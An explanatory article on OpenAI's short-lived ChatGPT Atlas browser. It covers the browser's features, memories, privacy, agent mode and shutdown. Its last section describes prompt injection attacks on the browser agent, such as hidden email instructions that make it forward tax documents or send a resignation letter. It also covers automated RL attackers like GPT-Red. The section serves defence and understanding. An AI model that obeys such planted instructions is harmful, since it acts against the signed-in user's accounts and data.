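# OpenAI's shutdown of the ChatGPT Atlas browser

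## What Atlas was and when it ended

ChatGPT Atlas was a web browser for Macs with OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, built in. OpenAI released it on October 21, 2025. On July 9, 2026, the company announced that it was retiring Atlas and that the browser would stop working on August 9.

OpenAI announced the shutdown in *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), a long post about other products, chiefly ChatGPT Work and a new ChatGPT desktop app with a built-in browser. ChatGPT Work is an agent (an AI system that carries out a task over many steps) for long office tasks. Atlas comes up in only two sentences, well down the page. OpenAI wrote that it would "begin sunsetting the standalone Atlas browser" and would tell users how to move to ChatGPT, but it gave no date.

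James Sun of OpenAI, who presented the browser team's updates on X, gave the date the same day. His post, reprinted in MacTrast's *OpenAI Shutting Down Its ChatGPT Atlas Browser*, called August 9 the "current targeted date for deprecation". This left some doubt about whether Atlas would stop working then, since software makers often "deprecate" a product by advising people to stop using it while it keeps running. OpenAI's help page for Atlas users, *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, stated more clearly that Atlas would stop working on August 9 and might not open or load pages after that.

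OpenAI closed Atlas as a separate program. Engadget's *OpenAI's browser isn't dead, it just moved to the ChatGPT app* (2026) objected to headlines that treated the closure as OpenAI's exit from browsers, because the company had split Atlas's functions between the new desktop app and a Google Chrome extension. Engadget also acknowledged that these did not fully replace Atlas. People who used Atlas as their main browser still had to find another one.

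### Browsers with an assistant inside

A web browser is a program that fetches web pages, displays them and sends what the user types or clicks back to the website. It also stores bookmarks, browsing history, saved passwords and cookies, the small files that let a website recognize returning visitors and keep them signed in. People use browsers for email, banking, shopping and a good deal of office software, so an assistant inside a browser can potentially reach much more than one in a separate chat window.

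An AI browser is a browser with an assistant that can read and discuss the page the user has open. Without one, a person who wants ChatGPT's help with a web page has to copy the text or take a screenshot. In Atlas, an "Ask ChatGPT" button opened a sidebar next to the page. *OpenAI unveils its Atlas web browser in a bid to supplant Google* (Oreskovic, 2025) described an example from the launch demonstration in which a user looking at running shoes on a shopping site could ask the chatbot whether they were suitable for a marathon. Atlas also had optional browser memories, which let ChatGPT draw on pages the user had visited earlier.

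An agentic browser goes further because its assistant can act on websites as well as read them, by clicking, filling in forms and moving between pages. Atlas did this in agent mode, a feature for paying users. In OpenAI's standard example, the user gives ChatGPT a recipe for a dinner party, and it finds a grocery store, fills the cart and places the order. George Chalhoub, commenting in the Berkman Klein Center's *Browser wars are back with a vengeance* (2025), called the change a move "from browsing to delegating" and thought it was probably the biggest shift since the browser became the gateway to the internet. His phrase describes agent mode but not the sidebar, which left the browsing to the user.

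OpenAI built Atlas on Chromium, the open-source software that also underlies Google's Chrome, according to Axios' *OpenAI is launching a web browser called Atlas* (2025). Anyone may build a product on open-source code, and several of Chrome's competitors use Chromium. It supplies the laborious part of a browser, the code that interprets a page, lays it out and runs the small programs embedded in it, so the maker of a new browser can concentrate on the features around the page.

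The first version of Atlas had little around the web page itself. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about OpenAI's new browser* called it "a stripped-down version of Chrome" with OpenAI's services in place of Google's. Because Atlas was built on Chromium, and people constantly find new security holes in browsers, OpenAI had to keep passing fixes on to users for as long as anyone ran it. OpenAI cited this need for updates on its help page when it told people to leave Atlas before the cutoff.

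### Why OpenAI wanted a browser

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in the launch livestream that AI offered a "rare once-a-decade opportunity to rethink what a browser can be about". He said browsers had seen little innovation since tabs, which date from the early 2000s. OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), said that search had quickly become one of ChatGPT's most-used features after OpenAI added it the year before, but that people's work, tools and context were all in the browser. An assistant built into the browser could therefore see what a user was trying to do without an explanation. OpenAI described the goal as a "super-assistant" and expected that most use of the web would eventually happen through agents.

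Oreskovic saw a commercial motive too, reading the launch as an attempt to make ChatGPT the place where people start when they go online, a position that Google held. The Atlas home page looked much like Google's, a white page with a box in the middle, but the box led to ChatGPT. It accepted questions for the chatbot, web searches and website addresses. A company that controls that box decides which service gets the question first, and with it the chance to show an advertisement or make a sale. Shares of Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell 3.6% on the news and closed 2.2% down, which suggests that investors took the threat somewhat seriously, at least briefly.

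The market research firm Forrester was more interested in what a browser would let OpenAI see and do. Forrester's *Don’t Call It A Browser War* noted that OpenAI could follow what users did outside ChatGPT, and that it would own part of the machinery on which its agents ran. Forrester's example was signing in. If the browser handles a user's logins, an agent can go to a shop as that user and buy something, whereas an agent without the login is stuck at the door. Axios agreed about the value of the data but added that a browser would probably raise OpenAI's costs without bringing in much revenue soon, except perhaps through new subscriptions. (OpenAI said it would not train its models on the pages people browsed unless they opted in, so the data was in the first place a means of tailoring ChatGPT to each user.)

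Atlas had to compete with Chrome, whose share of the world's browsing reached 71.86% in September 2025, the month before Atlas appeared, according to Sims's *Google Chrome dominance grows, hits record 72% market share*, which used figures from the web analytics firm StatCounter. That share includes browsing on phones and Windows computers, and Atlas ran on neither. Chrome's share of desktop browsing is a somewhat better comparison, and it was higher. EMARKETER's *Chrome cements dominance as Edge falters in browser race* put it at 73.7% that month, also from StatCounter. Microsoft's Edge, which comes installed on Windows computers, had 10.4%, down from 13.8% a year earlier. Apple's Safari, which comes installed on every Mac, had 5.7%. Neither Chrome figure isolates Mac users, the only people who could use Atlas.

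So even companies that preinstall their own browser had trouble getting people to use it. OpenAI, which lacked that advantage, offered users seven days of higher ChatGPT usage limits for making Atlas their default browser. Platformer asked why anyone would switch when ChatGPT already worked in its own app and in the browser they had, which in hindsight looks like the more awkward question.

Other companies were also releasing new browsers. The AI search company Perplexity had launched Comet in July 2025, and Opera, a browser maker since the 1990s, had recently released Neon. THE Journal's *OpenAI Launches AI-Powered Web Browser* (2025) listed Comet and The Browser Company's Dia among the rivals built around AI, alongside Chrome and Edge, whose owners could add AI features to browsers people already used.

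### Who could use it, and the versions that never came

Atlas launched worldwide, but only for Apple's macOS. ChatGPT users on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans could download it. Business customers got it as a beta, and Enterprise and Edu users could use it if their administrator enabled it. OpenAI offered agent mode as a preview to Plus, Pro and Business users, but not to Free users or to subscribers on Go, a paid plan.

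Setting up was simple enough. A new user signed in to ChatGPT and imported bookmarks, saved passwords and browsing history from their old browser.

Atlas was released only for the Mac. OpenAI wrote in the launch post that versions for Windows, iOS (Apple's system for iPhones) and Android were "coming soon", and Altman said the company wanted to reach Windows and mobile users "as quickly as we can". None of these versions came out. BGR's *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not released them even as public betas, and that Atlas was already behind Comet and Chrome for that reason.

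The Mac version fared better. In the launch post, OpenAI said it planned to add support for several user profiles, better tools for web developers, and ways for makers of ChatGPT apps to get their apps noticed in Atlas. OpenAI's release notes, *ChatGPT Atlas*, list improvements to the developer tools from November and separate profiles from December, but nothing about the apps up to March 10, 2026. OpenAI was evidently focused on making Atlas a fuller browser for its existing users, and much of what it added (tab groups, vertical tabs, importing extensions) was already available in other browsers.

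Four weeks after launch, OpenAI let users set Google as their default search engine in Atlas, which fits awkwardly with the ambition to replace Google as the starting point. In January it added an automatic mode that sent some queries to ChatGPT and others to Google.

### From launch to closure

Reuters reported in July 2025 that OpenAI was close to releasing a browser, according to the news agency's later article *OpenAI launches AI browser Atlas* (2025). Before the shutdown, in March 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would combine Atlas, the ChatGPT app and its coding agent Codex in one desktop program, as covered in Neowin's *OpenAI to merge Atlas browser, ChatGPT, and Codex*.

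| Date | Days since launch | Event |
|---|---|---|
| October 21, 2025 | 0 | OpenAI releases Atlas for macOS |
| November 18, 2025 | 28 | Vertical tabs; Google available as default search engine |
| December 18, 2025 | 58 | Several profiles under one ChatGPT login |
| January 21, 2026 | 92 | Tab groups; automatic choice between ChatGPT and Google |
| March 10, 2026 | 140 | Several ChatGPT accounts in one browser |
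| March 19, 2026 | 149 | News of the plan to merge Atlas, ChatGPT and Codex |
| July 9, 2026 | 261 | OpenAI announces the end of Atlas |
| August 9, 2026 | 292 | Date set for Atlas to stop working |

The release notes list 17 Atlas updates in the 140 days from its launch to March 10, 2026, or about one every eight days. All but three of those entries mention changes other than bug fixes. News of the merger plan came nine days after the March 10 update, so OpenAI was still adding features to the separate browser until shortly before then.

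Press reports gave Atlas different lifespans. Android Authority's *OpenAI is shutting down the ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) wrote of "only nine months", and TNW's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) gave in effect the same figure. TechRadar's *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year* (2026) gave ten months. The difference comes from the choice of end date and from rounding. Atlas lasted 261 days from launch to the shutdown announcement (eight months and 18 days, which rounds up to nine months) and 292 days from launch to the cutoff (nine months and 19 days, which rounds up to ten).

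## How Atlas read pages, remembered them and acted on them

ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's servers, so Atlas had to send it data from the user's Mac before it could help with a web page. What Atlas sent, and how long OpenAI kept it, depended on the feature. Sidebar questions involved the page on the screen, browser memories could draw on weeks of browsing, and agent mode worked inside whatever accounts the user had signed in to.

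### The sidebar

Users could type or speak questions in the "Ask ChatGPT" sidebar. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* listed explaining a page, extracting details from it and drafting text as typical uses. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, noted when Atlas came out that the sidebar automatically included the open page as context.

ChatGPT could also rewrite text inside the page. When users highlighted a passage in a form field and clicked the ChatGPT logo, a small window opened where they could ask for a shorter version or, in one of Platformer's examples, a Spanish translation. In November 2025, OpenAI added an "Insert" button for moving a draft from the sidebar into the page. From January 2026, Atlas suggested questions about the page even while the sidebar was closed, and from February users could save a prompt and call it up again with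 "@".

ChatGPT could read the pages a user opened unless the user had blocked the site. Users could block a site with the "ChatGPT page visibility" switch, found behind the lock icon in the address bar. According to OpenAI's *Web Browsing Settings on ChatGPT Atlas*, turning visibility off stopped ChatGPT from reading the site's pages and stopped Atlas from forming new browser memories of them. The switch did not affect chat history, so someone who had already discussed a bank statement in the sidebar had to delete that conversation separately to remove it from their account.

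OpenAI advised people to turn visibility off on sites that handle financial, medical or other sensitive data. But the list of blocked sites seems to have started out empty, so users had to identify each site themselves, ideally before opening it.

### What browser memories kept, and for how long

With browser memories on, a user could ask Atlas to reopen the Halloween decorations they had looked at the week before, an example given in The Washington Post's *ChatGPT just came out with its own web browser* (2025). On its home page, Atlas also used the memories to suggest things to do, and from February 2026 ChatGPT could use them to sort open tabs into groups. At the time, Google's Gemini assistant in Chrome could answer questions about a user's browsing history on request, but it did not store memories of what the pages contained.

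One of OpenAI's sample memories involves a recipe for butternut squash and black bean enchiladas. When the user opened the recipe, Atlas sent the page's content to OpenAI's servers, where software summarized it. Filters were supposed to keep out government ID numbers, bank account numbers, passwords, addresses, medical records and financial information. OpenAI blocked summaries altogether on some sites, such as adult ones. It deleted the page content right after summarizing it and used the summary to update the memories the user could see in settings. It deleted the summary within seven days.

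In OpenAI's example, the resulting memory was that the user was collecting ideas for vegetarian fall dinners and had looked at the enchiladas and a gallery of more than 25 recipes. A single memory could therefore combine several pages and add a guess about the user's purpose. Adam Fry, who led the product at OpenAI, told The Washington Post that Atlas might remember that someone had a trip coming up, preferred Delta Air Lines and used Google Calendar.

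People with macOS 26 could generate the summaries on their own computers, in which case the page contents did not go to OpenAI's servers.

Some early coverage gave a retention period of 30 days, while OpenAI's later help page on data controls gave seven. The two figures probably describe different things. The Day After AI's *OpenAI Launches Atlas* applied the limit of about 30 days to the finished memories, which users could review and manage, while OpenAI's seven days apply to the summaries it used to make them. The help page gives no expiry date for the finished memories, so OpenAI may have dropped a 30-day limit after launch, or the early coverage may have been wrong. OpenAI did keep signed-out chats in incognito windows for 30 days, which is another possible source of confusion.

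| What OpenAI held | How long it kept it |
|---|---|
| Content of a visited page | Until it had summarized the page |
| Filtered summary of the page | Up to seven days |
| Finished browser memory | No limit on OpenAI's help page; about 30 days according to The Day After AI |
| Signed-out chats in an incognito window | 30 days, apart from the user's account, to detect abuse |

To delete a memory, users had to delete the browsing history it came from. Archiving a memory only stopped ChatGPT from using it, and deleting chats did not affect browser memories. After a user deleted history, Atlas refreshed the memories to leave out the deleted pages. OpenAI warned that this could take some time, and that some memories might temporarily disappear or revert to an earlier version. A possible explanation is that some memories drew on several pages, so Atlas had to rewrite them when one of those pages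 was deleted.

Browser memories were separate from ChatGPT's older memory feature, which stores preferences that come up in conversation, and turning one off left the other on. A December 2025 update made the two easier to confuse. It let users right-click selected text on a web page and ask ChatGPT to remember it, but this saved the text to ChatGPT's memory, not as a browser memory.

OpenAI wrote on its privacy page that users could opt in to browser memories during setup or later in settings, but on its page about browsing settings it wrote that memories were on by default for new users. The Washington Post reported that Atlas built up memories if the user gave permission during setup, which fits the privacy page. Anil Dash (2025) complained in *ChatGPT's Atlas* that setup pushed people "very aggressively" to turn memories on. A setup screen with the switch already on would explain all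 of this, but that is a guess.

The filters also missed some of what OpenAI had meant them to stop. Lena Cohen, a technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told The Washington Post that in a test, Atlas kept a memory of registering for sexual and reproductive health services through Planned Parenthood Direct, along with the name of a real doctor. OpenAI responded that it had improved its systems and that Atlas was not meant to remember details of a user's medical care, according to Axios' *OpenAI's new browser sparks privacy, security concerns* (2025).

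Cohen's test doesn't show how often the filters failed. But the information they missed could put users at legal risk, since prosecutors in states that restrict abortion have used people's searches against them. Axios also mentioned a recent warrant for a user's ChatGPT history, reportedly the first of its kind, so investigators could conceivably have requested the memories too.

### Training, and controls for parents

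The "Include web browsing" setting, which allowed OpenAI to train its models on the pages people browsed, was off by default. Page content could still be used for training through a chat. If a user's ChatGPT account allowed training on conversations, which The Washington Post pointed out was the default, that permission carried over to Atlas and covered website content attached in the sidebar and any browser memories that informed the chat.

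With the default settings, an article that someone only read therefore stayed out of the training data, but one they asked the sidebar about might not have. OpenAI's term for the content it could use was content "you've attached", which presumably included a page that Atlas had added to the sidebar by itself. OpenAI did not train on content from Business and Enterprise customers. For people who turned on "Include web browsing", it also excluded pages whose owners had blocked GPTBot, its crawler for collecting training material.

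Dash wrote that Atlas stored everything a user did and used it to train an AI model about them. OpenAI's account of summaries and filters does not support the claim that it stored everything, but his worry about how much OpenAI could learn from a browser was reasonable. By default, the company also collected diagnostic logs, which could include technical details and publicly known web addresses. It said it used the logs to improve browsing and search and did not train models on them.

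Parental controls set up for ChatGPT also applied to chats in Atlas, and parents could turn off browser memories and agent mode. For users under 18, Atlas hid explicit links in search results, and only a linked parent account could change this. The filter did not affect ChatGPT's own answers, according to OpenAI's *Browsing the Web with ChatGPT Atlas*.

### Search and the open web

At launch, a search in Atlas showed ChatGPT's answer first, with conventional results in separate tabs for links, images, videos and news. To use a different search engine, users could type its address before the query, as in "duckduckgo.com kittens".

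Dash, a tech entrepreneur and writer, called Atlas an "anti-web browser" the day after its release, largely because of this arrangement. He had typed "Taylor Swift showgirl", expecting links to videos or playlists. He got some biographical information, a few photos and bullet points, with a handful of footnotes and no link to Swift's own website. He was bothered most by the presentation, because the answer looked like a web page and appeared after a search in a web browser, and he thought most people would take it for search results. The warning that ChatGPT could be inaccurate appeared once, among the other messages shown when Atlas was first run.

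Dash was right that OpenAI had designed the product this way. The links were one click away, but a person who thought they were already looking at search results had no reason to click. He was less convincing when he blamed the age of the model's training data for the lack of anything from the previous two or three weeks in the answer, because ChatGPT had been able to search the live web since 2024. It may not have run a proper search for his query.

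Dash also disliked having to type instructions. In OpenAI's demonstration, a team member searched for a document by typing "search web history for a doc about atlas core design". Dash argued that in another browser, a person would enter a word or two and recognize the document in a list. He compared Atlas to Zork, a text adventure game of the early 1980s whose players had to guess which wording the program would accept. His objection applies to the demonstration more than to Atlas as a whole, because Atlas also had an ordinary history page that people could search.

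Dash's remaining argument was that Atlas could give ChatGPT access to pages that OpenAI's crawlers might not have reached. Publishers had begun to block the crawlers that AI companies use to collect text, but no publisher wants to block its own readers, and ChatGPT could see a page when a reader opened it with the ChatGPT sidebar next to it. OpenAI's *Publishers and Developers* explained how site owners could keep their text out of the company's training data and ChatGPT's search summaries. It offered them no way to stop a reader from discussing an open page with ChatGPT, so Dash's criticism stands on this point.

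In its launch story, which CTV News carried, the Associated Press raised the concern that online publishers could lose visits, and therefore money, if ChatGPT summarized their work well enough. In a poll the agency helped run that summer, about 60% of Americans, and 74% of those under 30, said they used AI to find information at least some of the time.

OpenAI tagged the links in ChatGPT's search results so that publishers could count the visitors it sent them. That count leaves out people who read the summary without clicking through, and judging the Associated Press's concern requires knowing how many there are.

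OpenAI later changed how search worked, though it did not present the changes as a response to critics. In November 2025, it added a setting that let users make Google their default search engine and get a normal page of Google results, though Google had been putting AI-generated answers at the top of its results since 2024. In January 2026, an update added a mode called "Auto", which switched between ChatGPT and Google automatically. The same update displayed the links in ChatGPT's answers more prominently, in a vertical list.

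These changes addressed much of Dash's complaint about search. "Auto" could reasonably send a query like his to Google, although OpenAI didn't explain in its release notes how the mode routed queries. Whether publishers got more visits as a result is unknown.

### A grocery order in agent mode

At the launch, one of Altman's colleagues had the agent read an online recipe, work out the quantities for a certain number of diners and buy the ingredients online, as Michigan Public (2025) described. Pieced together from OpenAI's instructions and the launch coverage, an order like that went roughly as follows:

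1. The user opened the sidebar or a new tab, chose agent mode from the "+" menu and typed the request, for example to buy everything in a recipe for eight people. In an ordinary chat, ChatGPT might also offer to start opening tabs and clicking.
2. The agent started in the user's current browsing session. If the user was signed in to a grocery store's website, so was the agent. It could also consult browser memories, if the user had them on, to learn about sites the user had visited before.
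3. It read the recipe and worked out how much of each ingredient to buy.
4. On the store's website, it searched for the ingredients and added them to the cart. To tell what each button or menu did, it used ARIA tags, labels that web developers add so that screen-reading software can describe a page to blind people. A site with good labels was easier for the agent to use.
5. The user could watch, interrupt the agent or take over the browser at any point.
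6. Before paying, the agent stopped and asked the user to confirm. Once the task was over, it reported back in the side panel. The pages it had visited did not appear in the user's browsing history.

OpenAI was a little vague about when ChatGPT would ask for confirmation. In its launch post, it suggested asking ChatGPT to order the groceries to the user's house, but in the release notes from the same day it described only a full shopping cart "ready for delivery". According to the notes, OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to ask before only "many important actions". The Day After AI was more definite, reporting that the agent paused for explicit confirmation wherever payment came up. Still, training a model to ask makes it likely to ask but doesn't guarantee that it will.

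Atlas had a box for custom instructions where users could add their own rules, such as naming preferred sources or requiring approval at certain points in a task. These rules also depended on the model following them.

### What the agent could not do, and when it paused

OpenAI listed a number of actions as impossible for the agent, and these look more like fixed limits in the software. The agent could not:

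- run code in the browser, download files or install extensions
- open other apps on the Mac or reach its file system
- use passwords saved in Atlas or the data stored for filling in forms
- read or add to ChatGPT's own memories, as distinct from browser memories

A week after launch, OpenAI also gave the agent its own clipboard. Until then, the agent had shared the user's, so it may have been able to access text the user had copied for some other purpose.

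The ban on using saved passwords gave people limited protection, because an agent in a signed-in session seldom needs a password. In the grocery example, the agent could not fill in a card number saved in Atlas, but if the store's website already had a card on file, the agent was signed in to an account where that card was ready to use. This made the confirmation before payment especially important.

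On certain sensitive sites, such as bank sites, the agent paused to make sure the user was watching. OpenAI called this "watch mode" in its documentation for ChatGPT agent, the earlier product on which agent mode was based. The safeguards listed there also included refusing certain tasks and monitoring for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for the agent in a web page or email.

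The user could reduce the risk further by running the agent in logged-out mode, where it started without the browser's existing cookies and could not get into the user's accounts without specific approval. This made little difference when comparing prices or reading reviews. It made ordering groceries much less convenient, because the agent started without the user's saved address, past orders or payment details, and someone had to sign in before the order was finished. People were therefore most likely to give the agent access to their accounts for the tasks that OpenAI advertised.

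### How well agent mode worked

The most favorable test came from Elyse Betters Picaro, an editor at the technology site ZDNET. Briefly's *I let OpenAI's new ChatGPT Atlas browser do my Walmart shopping* describes how, after watching the launch demonstration, she asked the agent to order groceries and hardware supplies from Walmart for same-day delivery. It placed the order. She later used it to look for Disney on Ice tickets, and it found her front-row seats for $50 each, according to Briefly's *Should you trust AI agents with your holiday shopping*. She said this saved her some money and hassle.

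Android Authority had less luck, finding that the agent "rarely" worked and that its automated shopping could only fill a cart at Walmart. The agent can't have been limited to Walmart in general, given Picaro's tickets and a picture in OpenAI's launch post that shows it shopping on Instacart, a grocery delivery service. The limit may apply only to the stores the reviewer tried. Even so, both the best result and one of the worst involved Walmart, and success there is weak evidence of how the agent coped with an unfamiliar website.

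The agent got dates wrong for two testers. Dash asked for a direct flight for one person and specified the exact date and both airports. The agent navigated the airline's website smoothly but changed the date to one that was weeks off, and he noticed only when he was about to confirm the booking. In another review, *The ChatGPT Atlas browser still feels like Googling with extra steps*, the agent found a restaurant but reserved a table for this Friday when the request was for "next Friday". That mistake is easier to forgive because many people disagree about what "next Friday" means.

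The confirmation step, which OpenAI had presented mainly as a safeguard, also gave Dash a chance to catch an ordinary mistake before booking his flight. But a user who has to check the date, airports, number of passengers and price still does some of the work they meant to hand over. Dash estimated that entering the same details in a Google search took a tenth of the time, and the search led to a booking link for the correct day.

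Other testers also thought it was slow. After a few hours with Atlas, Platformer described its "excruciating slowness" and expected that agent mode would need several better models before it worked as advertised. Willison compared it to watching a first-time computer user painstakingly learn to work the mouse. He had yet to find a use for it but did not rule one out. John Gruber's blog post *Thoughts, Observations, and Links Regarding ChatGPT Atlas* (Daring Fireball, 2025) quoted Willison's remarks as similar to Gruber's own first impressions.

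The agent's slowness would have mattered less if it could work through long jobs while its user did something else, but it had trouble with that too. When Ars Technica tested it in 2025, automated tasks tended to stop after a few minutes, which limited its usefulness for anything long or complex, according to the site's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026). That might be enough time to order a dozen ingredients, but not to sort a crowded inbox.

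On February 24, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reduced the agent's "laziness" and made it more persistent on repetitive and tedious tasks, such as going through hundreds of emails to find the things the user needed to do. Earlier that month, it had improved the automatic switching between chat and agent mode, because some users had been sending ordinary questions to the agent by accident and getting stuck in agent mode.

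The February announcement gave no measure of how much longer the agent now kept going. Ars Technica repeated its complaint in July 2026, but it was referring to the previous year's test, so the complaint is not evidence that the fix failed. Most of the other hands-on reports also date from the first days after launch, when OpenAI warned that agent mode was an early version and might make mistakes on complex tasks.

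## How OpenAI defended the browser agent against hidden instructions

The wrong dates that testers caught in agent mode were accidental, but attackers can also cause errors deliberately with hidden instructions, a technique called prompt injection. OpenAI counted this among the most significant risks to Atlas. Two months after launch, it described how it was training the agent to resist such attacks, but it did not publish figures showing how much the training helped.

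### What an attacker could gain from a signed-in agent

An ordinary browser displays the words on a malicious page without acting on them. To do harm, an attacker has to exploit a flaw in the browser's code or fool the person reading, for instance with a fake login form. In Atlas, attackers could also target the agent, which read pages to decide what to do next and could then click and type in any account the user had signed in to.

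OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) illustrated the danger with a hypothetical example. A user asks the agent to summarize unread emails, one of which contains an attacker's instructions to forward the user's tax documents. If the agent follows those instructions, the attacker receives the documents.

OpenAI said an agent might also come across hostile instructions in calendar invitations, shared documents, forums, social media posts and web pages in general. Those instructions could lead the agent to do almost anything the user could do in a browser, including sending money and deleting files stored online.

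Brave, which makes a competing browser, warned that people signed in to a bank or email account could have money or private data stolen just by asking for a summary of a Reddit post, Futurism reported. Brave's researchers had found a weakness of this kind in Perplexity's Comet in August 2025. The warning applies more to Atlas's agent mode than to its sidebar, where hidden text could distort a summary but ChatGPT couldn't click on anything.

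### Why filtering cannot guarantee safety

Developers cannot rely on stripping out hostile instructions before the agent sees them. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explained why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He compared prompt injection with SQL injection, an older problem that programmers learned to fix.

SQL is a language that programs use to query databases. For years, attackers could type SQL into a text box on a website, and the site's database would run it as a command. These attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare, largely because developers began sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database treats anything the visitor types as data.

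Language models have no equivalent separation. The user's request and the contents of a web page both reach the model as text, and the model responds by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers can mark the outside text as data, or train the model to give its user's instructions priority. David C thought these methods were worth using because they make attacks harder, but they rely on the model to observe a boundary that its design does not enforce.

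He was warier of filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can keep rewording an instruction. Filtering is even harder for a browser agent because harmless pages are full of instructions too, such as the steps in a recipe or "choose a delivery time" on a grocery store's website. A filter strict enough to remove every instruction would stop the agent from doing its job.

David C recommended assuming that someone will eventually fool the model and using fixed rules outside it to limit what it can then do. He liked a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model reads something, its privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote it. An agent following this rule could no longer send messages from the user's account after opening a stranger's email, which would make the agent much safer but nearly useless for managing an inbox. Logged-out mode came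 closest to this in Atlas, with a similar loss of convenience.

### Findings from the first week

When OpenAI released Atlas, its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection "a frontier, unresolved security problem", as quoted in iTnews' *Researchers find vulnerabilities in OpenAI's Atlas agentic browser*. According to Fortune (2025), he also pointed to systems for quickly detecting and blocking attack campaigns, and to logged-out mode and watch mode.

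By then, people had already posted demonstrations of successful attacks on Atlas. One involved the clipboard, which may be why OpenAI soon gave the agent a separate one. Others used a few hidden words in a Google Doc. These demonstrations don't establish how often an attack would have worked on someone using Atlas normally.

The security company LayerX reported that attackers could plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory, a flaw it considered especially dangerous in Atlas (Paz, 2025, *ChatGPT Tainted Memories*). OpenAI rejected the claim, according to The Stack's *AI browsers off to a rocky start with OpenAI Atlas security issues*. LayerX also tried 103 real phishing attacks. Atlas let nearly all of them through, whereas Edge stopped 53% and Chrome 47%. The test measured how well the browsers protected human users, so training the agent would not have improved Atlas's result.

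### An attacker trained to find weaknesses

On December 22, 2025, OpenAI announced that it had updated the Atlas agent after its own red teaming found a new class of prompt injection. Red teaming means attacking one's own system to find weaknesses before others do. People usually do this work, as they had for Atlas, but OpenAI had now also built an AI model to search for attacks.

OpenAI trained this attacker by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different approaches and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. The attacker earned a reward for getting the browser agent to do something harmful. Reinforcement learning suits goals that take many steps, where success may become clear only at the end. For example, to make a bank transfer, the agent must find the right page, fill in several fields and submit them. According to OpenAI, the attacker learned to steer an agent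 through harmful tasks that took tens or hundreds of steps.

The attacker could test a draft in a simulator before committing to an attack. The simulator worked out how the Atlas agent would respond and returned a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. This record was more useful than a simple success or failure result because it showed where the agent treated the draft as suspicious or went back to its task. The attacker then revised the draft and tried again, usually several times.

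OpenAI thought this gave it an advantage over criminals, because it does not show outsiders the agent's full reasoning. The advantage is plausible but limited, since a criminal needs only one weakness that OpenAI has not found and fixed.

When the attacker found an attack that worked, OpenAI trained new versions of the agent against it, focusing on attacks that the current agent failed to resist. OpenAI wanted the agent to ignore the planted instructions and continue with the user's task. It had already released a version trained this way to all Atlas users when it announced the update.

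OpenAI also used the records of successful attacks to adjust the safeguards around the model, such as monitoring and the safety instructions it gave the agent with each task. It could then repeat the search against the improved agent. OpenAI planned to add techniques it saw real attackers using, so that the search would not depend entirely on attacks generated by its own model.

### The resignation letter

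OpenAI published one example of what the attacker had found. A user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. A malicious email in the inbox caused the agent to send the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead.

CyberScoop's *OpenAI says prompt injection may never be ‘solved’ for browser agents* described the example as hypothetical, in the sense that OpenAI had staged it and nobody had lost a job. But the attack did work on the agent, and the user had asked for nothing risky. In its post about the example, OpenAI wrote that it had designed its agents to ask for confirmation before sending an email, but it did not mention the agent doing so in this case. A user asked to confirm the email would have had a good chance of noticing the resignation.

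OpenAI said that the updated safeguards detected and blocked this attack, according to Tech Digest. This was to be expected, since OpenAI had used the attack to improve them. A better test would use attacks that were not used in the agent's training. OpenAI's post does not report results from such a test, or the share of attacks that succeeded before or after the update. A spokesperson declined to say whether the measures had measurably reduced successful attacks.

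The post also omits how many attacks the model found and whether any real attack on an Atlas user had succeeded. OpenAI didn't report whether the retrained agent had become worse at ordinary tasks, which would have been useful because an agent can resist more attacks by doing less.

The December post is good evidence that OpenAI was looking for weaknesses and fixing some of them, but readers can't tell from it how safe agent mode was for a person who left it signed in to their email.

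### GPT-Red and its 84%

On July 15, 2026, six days after announcing the end of Atlas, OpenAI introduced a new automated attacker called GPT-Red (OpenAI, 2026). The accompanying paper, *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), described its training in detail. OpenAI had been using earlier versions to train its main models since GPT-5.2, according to the paper, or GPT-5.3, according to the announcement. The attacker built for Atlas was probably part of the same line of work, though OpenAI doesn't make the connection in either publication.

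The main change was self-play, in which the attacker and defenders trained at the same time. Training rewarded GPT-Red for successful attacks and the defenders for resisting them while still completing the original task. Requiring the defenders to complete the task discouraged them from avoiding attacks by refusing to do it. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks.

Wallace and colleagues used many different defenders because, in early experiments with only one, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks. They restricted GPT-Red to what a real attacker might control, such as a single search result or part of a web page, and gave it no reward for attacks that broke the rules. The training took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent production models.

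To compare GPT-Red with people, OpenAI recreated scenarios from a 2025 prompt injection competition. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, while the human testers found one in 13%. Both figures are for attacks on GPT-5.1.

Part of GPT-Red's lead came from being able to test an attack on the target and improve it. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the human testers when it had to write an attack without trying it out, and considerably better when it could try attacks first. Wallace and colleagues cautioned that GPT-Red was not better than people at everything, since people might think of kinds of attack it had not found.

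These figures provide little evidence about Atlas. The tested model called software functions and read the results, without using a browser. The figures also count the scenarios in which an attack succeeded, so 84% is not the chance that any one malicious page would fool an agent. The paper mentions Atlas only as an example of an agent that works from screenshots, one of the settings in which GPT-Red trained. The paper also says GPT-Red had received less training on attacks involving images than on text attacks.

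Atlas users still have reason to take the results seriously, because GPT-Red found working attacks against every earlier model in the GPT-5 series, up to and including GPT-5.5. Atlas's agent had its own training and safeguards, but a determined attacker could very likely have fooled it at least once.

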